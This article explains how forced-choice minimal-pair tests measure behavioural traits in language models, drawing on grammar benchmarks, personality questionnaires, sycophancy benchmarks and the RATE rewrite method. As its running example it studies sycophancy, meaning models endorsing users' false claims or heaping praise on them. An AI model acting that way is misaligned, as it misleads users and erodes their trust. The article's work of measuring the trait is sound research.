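# Forced-choice minimal-pair tests for measuring one behavioural trait in a language model

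## What a forced-choice minimal-pair test measures

A forced-choice minimal-pair test measures one behavioural trait in a language model. The tester presents two short texts that differ in one respect, such as whether a reply flatters the user, and records which one the model favours. If the model favours the flattering text in most of several hundred pairs, the tester concludes that it leans towards flattery. The method takes its paired texts from linguistics and its forced-choice format from psychology.

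A minimal pair is two texts meant to differ only in one controlled feature, called the target feature. Any other difference, such as an extra word or a warmer tone, is an off-target change. In a forced-choice format, the respondent must pick one of the items offered and cannot abstain or answer freely. A behavioural trait is a tendency that shows across many of a model's replies, such as flattering the user, hedging or writing formally. Calling it a trait does not imply that the model has an inner personality.

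### How a model "prefers" a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" is far more probable than "Tokyo". A chatbot writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating.

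The same computation can score a sentence the model didn't write. The tester gives the model the sentence, gets the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. The product becomes very small, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Many report surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, which is zero for a certain token and large for a very unlikely one. In the simplest form of the test, the model "prefers" whichever text it assigns the higher probability.

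Asking the model directly whether it flatters people would be quicker, but the answer would also depend on other abilities. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still fail the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" Katz adds that the reasons a model writes out may be rationalisations after the fact. Both concerns also apply outside grammar.

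### The subtraction argument

If the trait is formality, a pair might be two replies to a customer, "I will help you with that" and "I will assist you with that". With invented numbers, suppose the opening "I will" has a probability of 0.02. After it, "help" has a probability of 0.10 and "assist" 0.05, and the ending "you with that" has 0.30 after either verb. The first reply then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0006 and the second 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0003, so the less formal reply is twice as likely. If "I will" were a hundred times less likely, both probabilities would fall a hundredfold and the ratio would still be 2. In logarithms, the ratio becomes a difference, log 0.0006 − log 0.0003 = log 2. Whatever the two texts share cancels, so a consistent preference across many pairs must come from the difference between them.

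The probability of the text before the point of difference cancels exactly, but the probability of the text after it cancels only if swapping the word leaves it unchanged. In the same example, if "you with that" had a probability of 0.60 after "assist", both replies would have a probability of 0.0006 and the preference would vanish, even though the probabilities of the two verbs had not changed. The preference for "help" may also reflect word frequency rather than informality, because "help" is much more common than "assist". Adding pairs such as buy/purchase and ask/enquire averages out the quirks of individual words, but it does not remove the frequency problem, because informal words tend to be more common than formal ones.

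Hu and colleagues put the argument on a formal footing for grammar. On their account the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express that message at all, written P(m), and on whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. Speakers make a grammatical slip with some small probability ε. For a correct sentence s, and a sentence s′ that expresses the same message with one error in it, they derive

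log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A is roughly constant within matched pairs; it covers the number of different errors a speaker could have made and the likelihood of neighbouring messages. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes log P(m), and only the cost of the error remains.

The derivation holds only if both sentences carry the same message. "He went to the store herself" may well score higher than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write about an unnamed man far more often than about a Cordelia, and that result would not be evidence about grammar. Hu and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write about a single moon more often than about several.

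They then tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The two log probabilities in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. Critics, including the linguist Evelina Leivada, had objected that if a model really grasped grammar, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without pairing them. Hu and colleagues found no good cut-off, and their theory predicts that there may be none. When they pooled the English sentences, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. In matched pairs, the same models favoured the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The gap is modest, but the reason for it also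 applies to traits. The probability of a single reply depends heavily on what the reply is about, so on its own it is a poor guide to whether the model tends to flatter.

### The linguistic source, and BLiMP

Linguists used minimal pairs long before language models existed. In the study of speech sounds, "let" and "lit" show that English treats their vowels as distinct, because changing only the vowel produces a different word. Students of syntax apply the same idea to sentences. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-established test in which a native speaker sees "The cat is on the mat" beside "The cat are on the mat" and has to pick one, which is a forced choice between the members of a minimal pair. Katz credits Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen with introducing this approach in 2018 as a way to evaluate language models systematically.

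*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which set the pattern for later work, contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, grouped under 12 grammatical phenomena. Each set isolates one contrast, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself". A script generates the pairs by filling linguist-written templates with items from a vocabulary of over 3,000. The two sentences in a pair contain the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one of them; in some sets, only the word order changes. The templates occasionally produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but this doesn't harm the comparison because both sentences in the pair are equally implausible.

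Because a script had written the pairs, Warstadt and colleagues checked whether people perceive the contrasts. Twenty raters judged five pairs from each set, 6,700 judgements in all, in a forced-choice task like the one given to the models. The majority chose the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual raters chose it in 88.6% of their judgements. A set entered the benchmark only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five sampled pairs, and two further sets failed that condition. GPT-2, the best of the four models they tested, scored 81.5%.

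Agreement of this sort shows that the intended contrast is real to speakers, but not that it is the only difference within the pair. Taktasheva and colleagues also checked for other differences in their Russian benchmark. Twenty linguistics students judged whether each sampled pair isolated its phenomenon without ambiguity, and 94.35% of the pairs passed. Anyone writing pairs for flattery or hedging needs this kind of check more than a vote on which sentence sounds better.

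Warstadt and colleagues also caution against reading too much into a good score. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical because "find" must have no object after "what", but "Brett knew that many waiters find" is ungrammatical because the verb needs one after "that". The models more or less detected the error when a sentence with "what" had an extra object, but missed it when a sentence with "that" had no object. A tester who used only one of these contrasts would have concluded that the models had learned the whole rule or none of it. Claims about a behavioural trait should likewise rest on several kinds of pair.

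### The psychological source

Psychologists adopted forced choice because people's descriptions of themselves are unreliable. When respondents rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5, their answers are open to response biases. Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) single out social desirability and acquiescence in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, whether or not they are accurate. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

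A forced-choice test replaces the rating scale with a choice between two or more statements that would make respondents look about equally good, and they pick the one that describes them best. Someone who wants to make a good impression gains little by picking one statement over another, so it is easier to answer accurately. Respondents also can't agree with everything. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) traces the first research on the format to the 1940s. The US Army was an early user. *Comparison of the Rating Check List (RCL) and Forced Choice List (FCL)* (1946) compared the format with a checklist on which raters marked, on a five-point scale, how well phrases such as "commands the respect of his men" fitted an officer.

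Kreitchmann and colleagues gave psychology students the same sixty statements both as ratings and as forced choices, and the forced-choice scores were considerably less reliable. In *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, Bäckström and Björklund (2023) dispute that forced choice screens out social desirability at all.

When a language model has to name one of two options, their order can decide the outcome, a bias that is separate from any tendency to give answers that look good. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a trained preference between animals with 40 forced-choice questions, each asked in both orders, and the direction of the preference often reversed when the order did. Its main analysis did not rely on forced choice for individual pairs. The usual remedy is to counterbalance the test by presenting each pair in both orders,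 or under both labels, so that a preference for one position or label averages out. But a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 50% on a counterbalanced test, as does a model that is indifferent between the two texts, so the tester also has to look at the answers for each order separately.

### From grammar to behaviour

Each pair in BLiMP has a correct answer. People agree that "Many girls insulted herself" is wrong, so a model that favours it half the time has failed. For most traits, neither item is an error. An assistant may properly say "help" or "assist", so a score of 50% is a finding about the model rather than a failure.

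Some linguistic benchmarks already relax the requirement that one option be correct. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of Romanian pairs, includes 20 items in which both sentences are grammatical but one should sound more natural, for instance because it leaves out a subject pronoun that Romanian does not need. Native speakers chose the expected sentence 97.1% of the time, so there was still a consensus to measure the models against. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a test of Google's Gemma 4, has no expected answers. The experimenters picked pairs of single words, such as Scrum/Kanban (two methods of managing projects), so that either word could plausibly answer the same question in each of four counterbalanced arrangements. When a pair has no right answer, human raters can still confirm that one text is more formal or more flattering than the other, but they cannot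 confirm that the model chose correctly, so other evidence is needed to show that the test works.

In a full reply, the target feature also no longer fits into one word. Flattery can be in an adjective, but also in what the reply mentions first, what it leaves out and how warmly it closes. A rewrite that removes the flattery and still reads naturally will usually change the length, the tone and some of the information too. The theory of Hu and colleagues does not fully apply here, because it relies on the two sentences in a grammatical pair sharing a message, which cancels when they are compared. Flattery is part of the message, so a pair that varies it cannot hold the whole message constant. The tester has to decide which parts of the content belong to the trait and keep the rest the same. Losing the shared message is the main drawback of moving from words to full replies, and no scoring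 formula can correct for it.

The result is a relative preference, not an amount of the trait. If a model picks the flattering reply in 80% of pairs, it does not follow that 80% of its own replies flatter, or that any do, since it might never write either text unprompted. The percentage also depends on how much the two texts differ. The same model might prefer mild praise to a neutral remark in most pairs but reject gushing praise in nearly all of them, so a tester who used only the first kind of pair would report that it flatters, and one who used only the second would report that it is blunt. Psychologists face a related problem with questionnaires that make people choose between statements about different traits. Some scoring methods yield what Martínez and Salgado call ipsative scores, which rank the traits within one person and do not allow comparison between people. A minimal pair avoids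 this problem because it sets more of one trait against less of the same trait. But two models' percentages are comparable only if both models faced the same pairs in the same format.

### The steps of a test

*Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* recommends building a human personality test by first settling the traits and statements, then rating how desirable each statement sounds, then choosing the format, and finally assembling the items. A test for a language model follows a similar order.

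1. Define the trait by something a reader can point to in a text, and choose the target feature that will stand for it.
2. Write the pairs so that the two members share everything except the target feature, and have people check them for off-target changes.
3. Score the choice. This means settling on a readout, the way of obtaining the model's preference: the probability of each text, an answer letter, a score from a reward model (a model that rates replies during training) or an answer in free text.
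4. Remove response bias by counterbalancing order and labels, and by matching the two items for social desirability where the trait allows it.
5. Validate the result against the model's behaviour in dialogue. If models that score high on the flattery pairs do not flatter users more than models that score low, the pairs have measured something other than flattery.

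## Defining the trait and deciding where the single difference goes

Sycophancy is usually defined as telling users what they want to hear. A tester can't write a minimal pair from that definition, because two people could read the same reply and disagree about whether it fits. The test needs an operational definition, a rule that lets a stranger mark the feature as present in one text and absent from another. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats a model's traits as consistent patterns of behaviour.

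### From a trait word to a feature

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses a common kind of loose definition for sycophancy. The researchers used a judge model, a language model that labels another model's replies, to score each reply from 0 to 100. Their rubric combined excessive agreement, praise, validation and a shift towards the user's viewpoint. A score of 60 could therefore come from lavish compliments on correct work or from polite endorsement of a mistake.

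A forced-choice test built on the same definition has the same problem. Suppose it contains 50 pairs about praise and 50 about agreement. If one model always picks the flattering reply but never endorses a false claim, and another does the reverse, both score 50%. With 70 praise pairs and 30 agreement pairs, they would score 70% and 30%, so their ranking would depend on how many pairs of each kind the tester wrote.

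Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use much tighter definitions. They write c for the user's claim, y for the model's answer and y* for the correct answer, and define

sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y*

genuine agreement: y = c and c = y*

If the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic. They define sycophantic praise separately, as exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the answer is right. Among borderline phrases, they count "terribly effective" as praise but not "perfectly adequate". To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they use only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion.

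On these definitions, a reader can identify praise from the reply alone, but needs the prompt and the correct answer to identify sycophantic agreement. For example, "I think 18 − 12 = 5" can be sycophantic if the user made the same claim, but is otherwise just an error. Questions of taste or politics have no correct answer, so *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the reply with the model's own earlier position instead. It counts a reply as opinion sycophancy when a model that has taken a neutral stance then endorses the user's opinion as its own.

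### One trait or several

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked what people perceive as sycophancy when there is no right answer to check. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements covering nine possible facets. They kept eight, which fell into three groups:

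- Uncritical Agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

The ratings also shared a general factor, which accounted for an estimated 70% of the variation in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third (ω_h = 0.70 and 0.61). But a one-factor model fitted the third study's data significantly worse than a three-factor model.

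The conversations may account for part of the common core. The researchers drew them from chatbots prompted either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery rose and fell together. Rehani and colleagues suggest that future work use chatbots that are high on one facet and low on the others, which would show how far the facets vary independently.

Perceived sycophancy also correlated with perceived empathy (0.32 and 0.24 in the two studies). The correlation came from Excitement (0.45 in both) and Uncritical Agreement (0.34 in both), while Obsequiousness was almost unrelated to empathy (0.09 and −0.06). If a writer removes agreement and enthusiasm along with the flattery, the reply will therefore probably seem less caring too, and a model that rejects it may be rejecting it for its coldness. This is less likely when the two replies differ only in flattery.

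Rehani and colleagues then had three language models apply the scale, and all three separated the sycophantic chatbots from the others on every facet, much more sharply than people had. On Excitement, human raters in the second study gave the sycophantic chatbots 3.93 out of 5 and the others 3.51, while GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76 on a larger set of the same conversations. GPT-4 may have been scoring an overall impression of sycophancy, which would make it a poor check on whether a pair varies only one facet.

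Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that sycophancy is several traits rather than one. Vennemeyer and colleagues altered this activity to raise a model's rate of sycophantic agreement with little effect on praise, and vice versa. This shows that the two can vary separately, but not that they usually do, so a model that flatters more than other models might also agree more. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues that explicit praise and quieter forms of validation are different expressions of a shared tendency to flatter and affirm.

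A tester who compares two replies can separate praise from agreement, but can't expect to separate motives that barely change the wording. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave a model 948 situations involving social pressure, under personas that agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A judge model that saw only the replies identified the persona 57.8% of the time, although a simple classifier could identify it perfectly from the model's internal activity.

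The safest approach is to treat praise and agreement as separate traits, write a set of pairs for each, and compare the scores across many models. If models that score high on one set also score high on the other, combining the two scores is defensible.

### Three places for the difference

The target feature can sit in the replies, in the prompt or in a statement the model makes about itself.

| Place | First text | Second text | What the test measures |
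|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Is my cover letter ready?" | "You write brilliantly. The second paragraph repeats the first." | "Thanks for sharing. The second paragraph repeats the first." | Preference among outputs |
| Prompt | "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" | "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is it?" | Sensitivity to a cue |
| Self-description | "I tend to agree with people." | "I tend to disagree with people." | How the model describes itself |

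In the first design, the user's question stays the same and the model favours one of two replies. This design suits praise, hedging and formality, which are visible in the reply itself. Both replies here make the same criticism in the same number of words, and only the opening changes. But "Thanks for sharing" is also a courtesy, so the pair compares praise with thanks rather than with an opening that has no courtesy. Longer replies can differ in more of these unintended ways, and the next section explains how to rewrite them to isolate the feature.

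The prompt design works well for measuring agreement with the user. The model answers each of the two prompts separately with yes or no, and the tester looks for answers that change when the user's opinion appears. Because the tester writes the prompts and the answers are short, this design keeps much of the control of a grammatical minimal pair. But adding the opinion also makes the prompt longer and, when the model is unsure of the answer, gives it some evidence. A person who did not know Australia's capital could reasonably give weight to a confident companion's answer. Using only questions that the model answers correctly without the opinion reduces this problem.

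Whether the model shifts towards a correct answer or towards an error also matters. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) notes that SycEval, another sycophancy benchmark, separates the two. A test that includes only false user opinions can't distinguish a model that resists only mistaken users from one that also resists users who are right.

For matters of opinion, the tester can present opposite stances. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) includes prompts that give the user's stance, followed by "Do you agree with this statement?" A model that answers yes to both a stance and its opposite is not reporting a settled view. It may be deferring to the user, or it may agree with any statement, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence when they find it in questionnaire responses. Presenting the same stances without attributing them to anyone would help to separate these explanations.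 The paper also tests a prompt that casts the model as an expert giving an honest assessment of what "a user claims". This helps to check whether a result holds when the prompt is reworded, but the two prompts are not a minimal pair because they differ in the model's role, the request for honesty and the attribution.

Self-descriptions are the easiest pairs to write, but a model's choices between them are the hardest to interpret. A model may avoid "I tend to disagree with people" only because it sounds unpleasant. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, also found that models' self-ratings poorly predicted the advice they gave.

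### Beacon: a forced choice between replies

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025) tests sycophancy with 420 single-turn prompts, each paired with a "principled" and a "sycophantic" reply. Most prompts came from online forums, including Reddit's *Change My View* and *Am I the Asshole*, and language models wrote fewer than 30%. Annotators chose the reply with the stronger reasoning and rated both replies from 1 to 5 for critical thinking and fluency.

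In one item, a manager asks whether to give a good review to a colleague who missed deadlines during a divorce. The sycophantic reply praises the manager's empathy and recommends a positive review. The principled reply recommends giving honest feedback and offering support separately. The sycophantic reply scored 2 for critical thinking and 5 for fluency, while the principled reply scored 5 for critical thinking and 4 for fluency.

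The researchers tested twelve models on 75 items, chosen to include many in which the two replies were close in quality. Each model's score is the percentage of items on which it chose the same reply as the annotators.

| Model | Agreement with annotators | Disagreements out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 96.00% | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 94.67% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 27B, GPT-4o | 93.33% each | 5 each |
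| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.00% | 9 |
| Mistral 7B, Command R+ | 86.67% each | 10 each |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.67% | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.00% | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 | 0.00% each | 75 each |

The three lowest scores are not evidence of sycophancy. Random guessing would score about 50%, and Pandey and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to models that failed to answer with a single letter, which the scoring counted as disagreement. Only two items separate first place from the three models tied for third. The researchers also sort each model's errors by type and report that two-thirds of Mixtral's came from a preference for a polite tone, but Mixtral made only three errors. The scores also don't support their claim that the bias grows with model size, because the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as DeepSeek Chat V3.1, which has 671 billion.

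The two replies in a Beacon pair differ in more than one feature. In the divorce item, the praise, the recommendation and the quality of the argument all change. Across the dataset, the replies that annotators preferred averaged 96 words and the others 104. Annotators picked the better reply by its reasoning, so the replies differ in reasoning by design. Some pairs don't cleanly separate the two kinds of advice. One user asks whether to tell a partner again that the emotional work in their relationship is uneven. Both replies discourage it, and the clearest difference is that the "sycophantic" one calls the user "more emotionally in tune".

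The instructions make the test an even less direct measure of a preference for flattery. Pandey and colleagues' published prompt warns the model that it tends to be too polite and too empathetic, then asks which reply "demonstrates stronger reasoning". A model that tends to flatter could still answer correctly. The wording of the warning also affects the score. Gemma 2's fell from 93.33% to 61.33% when the researchers substituted warnings tailored to each model. Beacon is better read as a test of whether a model can recognise sound advice when the weaker advice is more agreeable.

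### Google's scenario tests

Taubenfeld and colleagues started from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They collected 332 statements, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", and removed duplicates and filler to leave 260. They kept the 155 that they could turn into advice. For example, they turned a statement about trying to see things from the viewpoint of someone who has upset you into a recommendation to do so. They dropped "I sweat when anxious" because it had no equivalent as advice.

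For each remaining statement, a language model wrote 16 scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions, one in line with the statement and one against it. Three people checked each of the 2,480 scenarios, and a single objection removed a scenario, which left 2,262. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers shuffled the statements in a sample of 100 scenarios, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. Ten people from a pool of 550, who lived mainly in the United States and Britain, then chose the preferable action in each scenario.

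The 25 models ranged from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each model answered every scenario 20 times, in its own words and in no more than two sentences, and was instructed to recommend exactly one action. A judge model matched 96% of the answers to an action. In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

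The main measure is the trait-positive rate, the share of answers that recommend the action showing the trait. If a model recommends the impulsive action in 14 of 20 answers and 3 of 10 people prefer it, the rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. Taubenfeld and colleagues also recorded whether the model usually recommended the action that most people preferred. Where 80% to 90% of people agreed, even the strongest models usually recommended the other action in roughly 15% to 20% of scenarios, and many models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did little better than chance. Where people split evenly, a model still gave the same recommendation in over 90% of its answers on average.

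The checkers confirmed that the two actions in a scenario oppose each other on the trait, but the actions also differ in other ways. Booking the trip is more impulsive than waiting, and it also costs money. In another scenario, a manager who is frightened of layoffs can hide the fear or admit it to the team. Hiding it shows more emotional control but less candour. Taubenfeld and colleagues varied the scenarios rather than isolating the trait. For each statement, they asked for some scenarios that favoured the trait, some that opposed it and some that were balanced. This averages out differences that change from one scenario to the next, but not those that nearly always accompany the trait, as financial or social risk may accompany impulsiveness.

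The human answers give the test a baseline that Beacon lacks. People chose the empathetic action in about 42% of judgements, so a model that chose it half the time would favour it more than people did. Free-text answers also avoid the formatting failures that ruined three of Beacon's scores. But most models hedged unless told to commit to one action, and because the test gives that instruction, the same design could not measure hedging as a trait.

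Even a clean result would only show what a model advises, which may differ from how it behaves. For example, a model that tells users to stand up to their boss may never contradict a user itself. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) raises a related doubt about people's answers to such scenarios, which may reflect their knowledge of when a trait is useful rather than how much of it they have.

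### A checklist for choosing a design

1. Write the rule for spotting the feature, with one near miss that does not count. If two readers mark the same ten texts differently, rewrite the rule.
2. If a reader can see the feature in the reply alone, put the difference in the replies. If it depends on what the user believes, put it in the prompt. Use statements about oneself only to study self-description.
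3. For pairs of replies, keep the facts and the recommendation the same. If the feature can't be removed without changing them, choose a narrower feature or report the result as a preference for the whole bundle.
4. For pairs of prompts, record the model's answer without the user's opinion, and include opinions that are right as well as wrong.
5. Ask about the thing being measured. A question about reasoning will not reveal a taste for praise.
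6. If the trait appears only in choices with real consequences, use varied scenarios and collect human answers as a baseline.
7. Score each facet separately, and count unusable answers apart from genuine choices.

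## Writing full-sentence pairs that differ in one feature

Pairs that differ in one word are usually easy to write. Suppose a user asks, "Will my new passport arrive before my flight on 3 June?" and the reply is "Probably not. Renewals take about six weeks." Replacing "about" with "approximately" makes the reply more formal. The facts, the word count and the level of certainty stay the same, although "approximately" is a longer and rarer word.

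Making the same reply warmer is much harder. A natural version might be "I'm sorry, that sounds stressful! Renewals can take about six weeks, so it might be tight, but you could ask for the urgent service." The reply has grown from 7 words to 24 and adds a useful tip. It is also less certain, because "Probably not" has become "might be tight". A model that prefers this version may be responding to any of these changes rather than to the sympathy.

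A stricter writer would add only an apology to one reply and an opening of the same length to the other, giving "I'm sorry, probably not. Renewals take about six weeks" and "In short, probably not. Renewals take about six weeks." Both have nine words and make the same claims. But the pair now tests whether the model prefers a two-word apology, which is a small part of warmth, and "in short" is a little brisk rather than neutral. Controlling a pair more tightly tends to make it cover less of the trait.

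### Templates, hand-writing and rewriting

Templates give the most control. A tester could write one reply with a slot for praise and fill it with fifty compliments, much as in the grammar benchmark BLiMP. But every pair then has the same structure, so one accidental cue can appear in all of them.

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules that ignore grammatical structure and tested them on BLiMP and Zorro, a similar benchmark with a smaller vocabulary for models trained on speech to children. Picking the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solves one set of Zorro pairs perfectly, and another set requires only checking for the word "more" or "fewer". The rules averaged 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP, where GPT-2 scored 81.5%. The comparison with GPT-2 isn't a fair one, because the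 researchers wrote the rules to fit the sentences, but it shows that a high score does not require any knowledge of grammar.

They also questioned whether implausible sentences such as BLiMP's are harmless, because the oddness could interact with the contrast under test. They cite evidence that it may affect people's judgements even in forced-choice tasks. A trait test could have the same problem if a template produces a nonsensical question, because a warm answer to it may look stranger than a flat one.

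Hand-written pairs can be more varied and more plausible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset, which other linguists assembled from a leading journal and a syntax textbook. It has eight hand-built sentences for each of 519 sentence types. One contrast is "John tried to win" against "John tried himself to win". Models fell further short of people on these sentences than on BLiMP. But hand-writing did not remove every shortcut. After a correction for sentence length and word frequency, a simple model that looks at only three words at a time did about as well as the small neural models.

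Human writers can also write pairs without a clear idea of what the pairs should measure. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, both from 2020, used sentences by crowd workers to measure whether language models prefer stereotypes. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined both in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021) and found that benchmarks of this kind often failed to make clear what they were measuring and relied on unstated assumptions about what counts as a stereotype. The writers needed a rule for the feature before they started, and writing more pairs would not have made up for the lack of one.

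Editing by fixed rules avoids some of the variation between human writers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used substitutions and normalisation rules to neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases in existing replies. They kept an edited reply only if it stayed close to the original, and edits to maths and code also had to preserve elements such as numbers. They used the edits to find training examples on which a reward model relied too heavily on surface cues, and gave those examples less weight. This raised a small reward model's accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, a test of reward models, from 41.3% to 50.0%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may still alter useful information or leave part of the cue in place. A fixed list of substitutions also cannot convincingly add a trait such as warmth.

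Most recent work therefore has a language model do the rewriting. The tester gives it a reply and an instruction such as "make this warmer but change nothing else". The results read naturally and are cheap to produce, but the model usually also changes things the tester didn't ask it to.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), a method that corrects for the rewriter's unwanted edits. It estimates how much a feature changes the score a reward model gives a reply. R(y) is the score of reply y, and the feature is either present (1) or absent (0).

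**The naive comparison** takes a collection of existing replies and subtracts one average from another:

average R of replies with the feature − average R of replies without it

If the warm replies in the collection are also longer or better spelled, the difference includes the effects of length and spelling. Collecting more replies doesn't help, because the larger collection has the same imbalance.

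**The single rewrite** compares each reply with an edited version of itself. Write Re(y, 1) for the reply after a language model has rewritten it to have the feature. For a reply that originally lacks the feature, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

Rewriting one text to create the other keeps the topic the same, and usually most of the content. But only one of the two texts has been through the rewriter. If the rewriter also fixes typos and smooths the grammar, the estimate includes the effect of those edits.

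**The double rewrite** sends the edited reply back through the rewriter to remove the feature again, and compares the two rewritten texts:

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

If a reply originally has the feature, the rewriter first removes the feature and then restores it. RATE averages these differences over many replies. It can also average separately over replies that originally had the feature and replies that lacked it, because the effect may differ between them.

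In an invented example, a reply that lacks warmth scores 1.0, its warm rewrite scores 2.5, and a second rewrite that removes the warmth scores 2.2. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of warmth is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, while RATE's estimate is 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3. The original and the second rewrite both lack warmth, so the 1.2-point difference between them apparently comes from polish that the rewriter added incidentally.

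The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting errors do not depend on direction: the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change whether it adds the feature or removes it. The second is that the effect of these changes on the score is additive, so a corrected typo is worth the same in a warm reply as in a plain one. The score of a rewritten text then splits into f, which depends on the feature and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and g, which depends on the unwanted changes. With a and b for the unwanted changes present after the first and second rewrite, the difference is

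[f(1) + g(a)] − [f(0) + g(b)] = [f(1) − f(0)] + [g(a) − g(b)]

Because a and b come from the same distribution, the last bracket averages zero over many replies. It can still be large in a single pair, so the method doesn't guarantee that any particular pair differs only in the feature. Forced-choice tests count wins instead of averaging scores. If both assumptions hold and the feature has no effect, the leftover noise favours each text equally often, and the win rate is still near 50%. If the feature does have an effect, the noise will usually pull the win rate towards 50% and make the preference look weaker than it is.

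#### The vowel-and-typos test

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the reviews to change how they began. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being told to.

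In one case, a misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which began with "Great", and the rewrite of that rewrite, which began with "It" again, both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the impression that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimates stayed close to zero.

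Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive comparison gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, and they suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One of the models had been given training meant to reduce that bias. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than it first appeared, and the training may have made it penalise complexity instead.

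#### When the assumptions fail

The vowel test suits the method well because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions. Warmth suits it less well because a rewriter tends to add words when making a reply warmer and remove them when making it plainer. If the warm version is always 15 words longer, that difference remains after both rewrites, and RATE's estimate of the reward for warmth includes any reward for length. The same concern applies to the length result, since longer rewrites often add facts and shorter ones drop them.

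Reber and colleagues' published samples include a clearer failure. They instructed GPT-4o to make a positive reply negative, and it replaced "is able to" with "is unable to" in a claim about what a criminal justice degree can do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the original meaning. RATE would record an effect of 0.07 for positive sentiment, but the negative version is also false. The second rewrite cannot cancel this change in meaning, because it reverses the meaning along with the sentiment.

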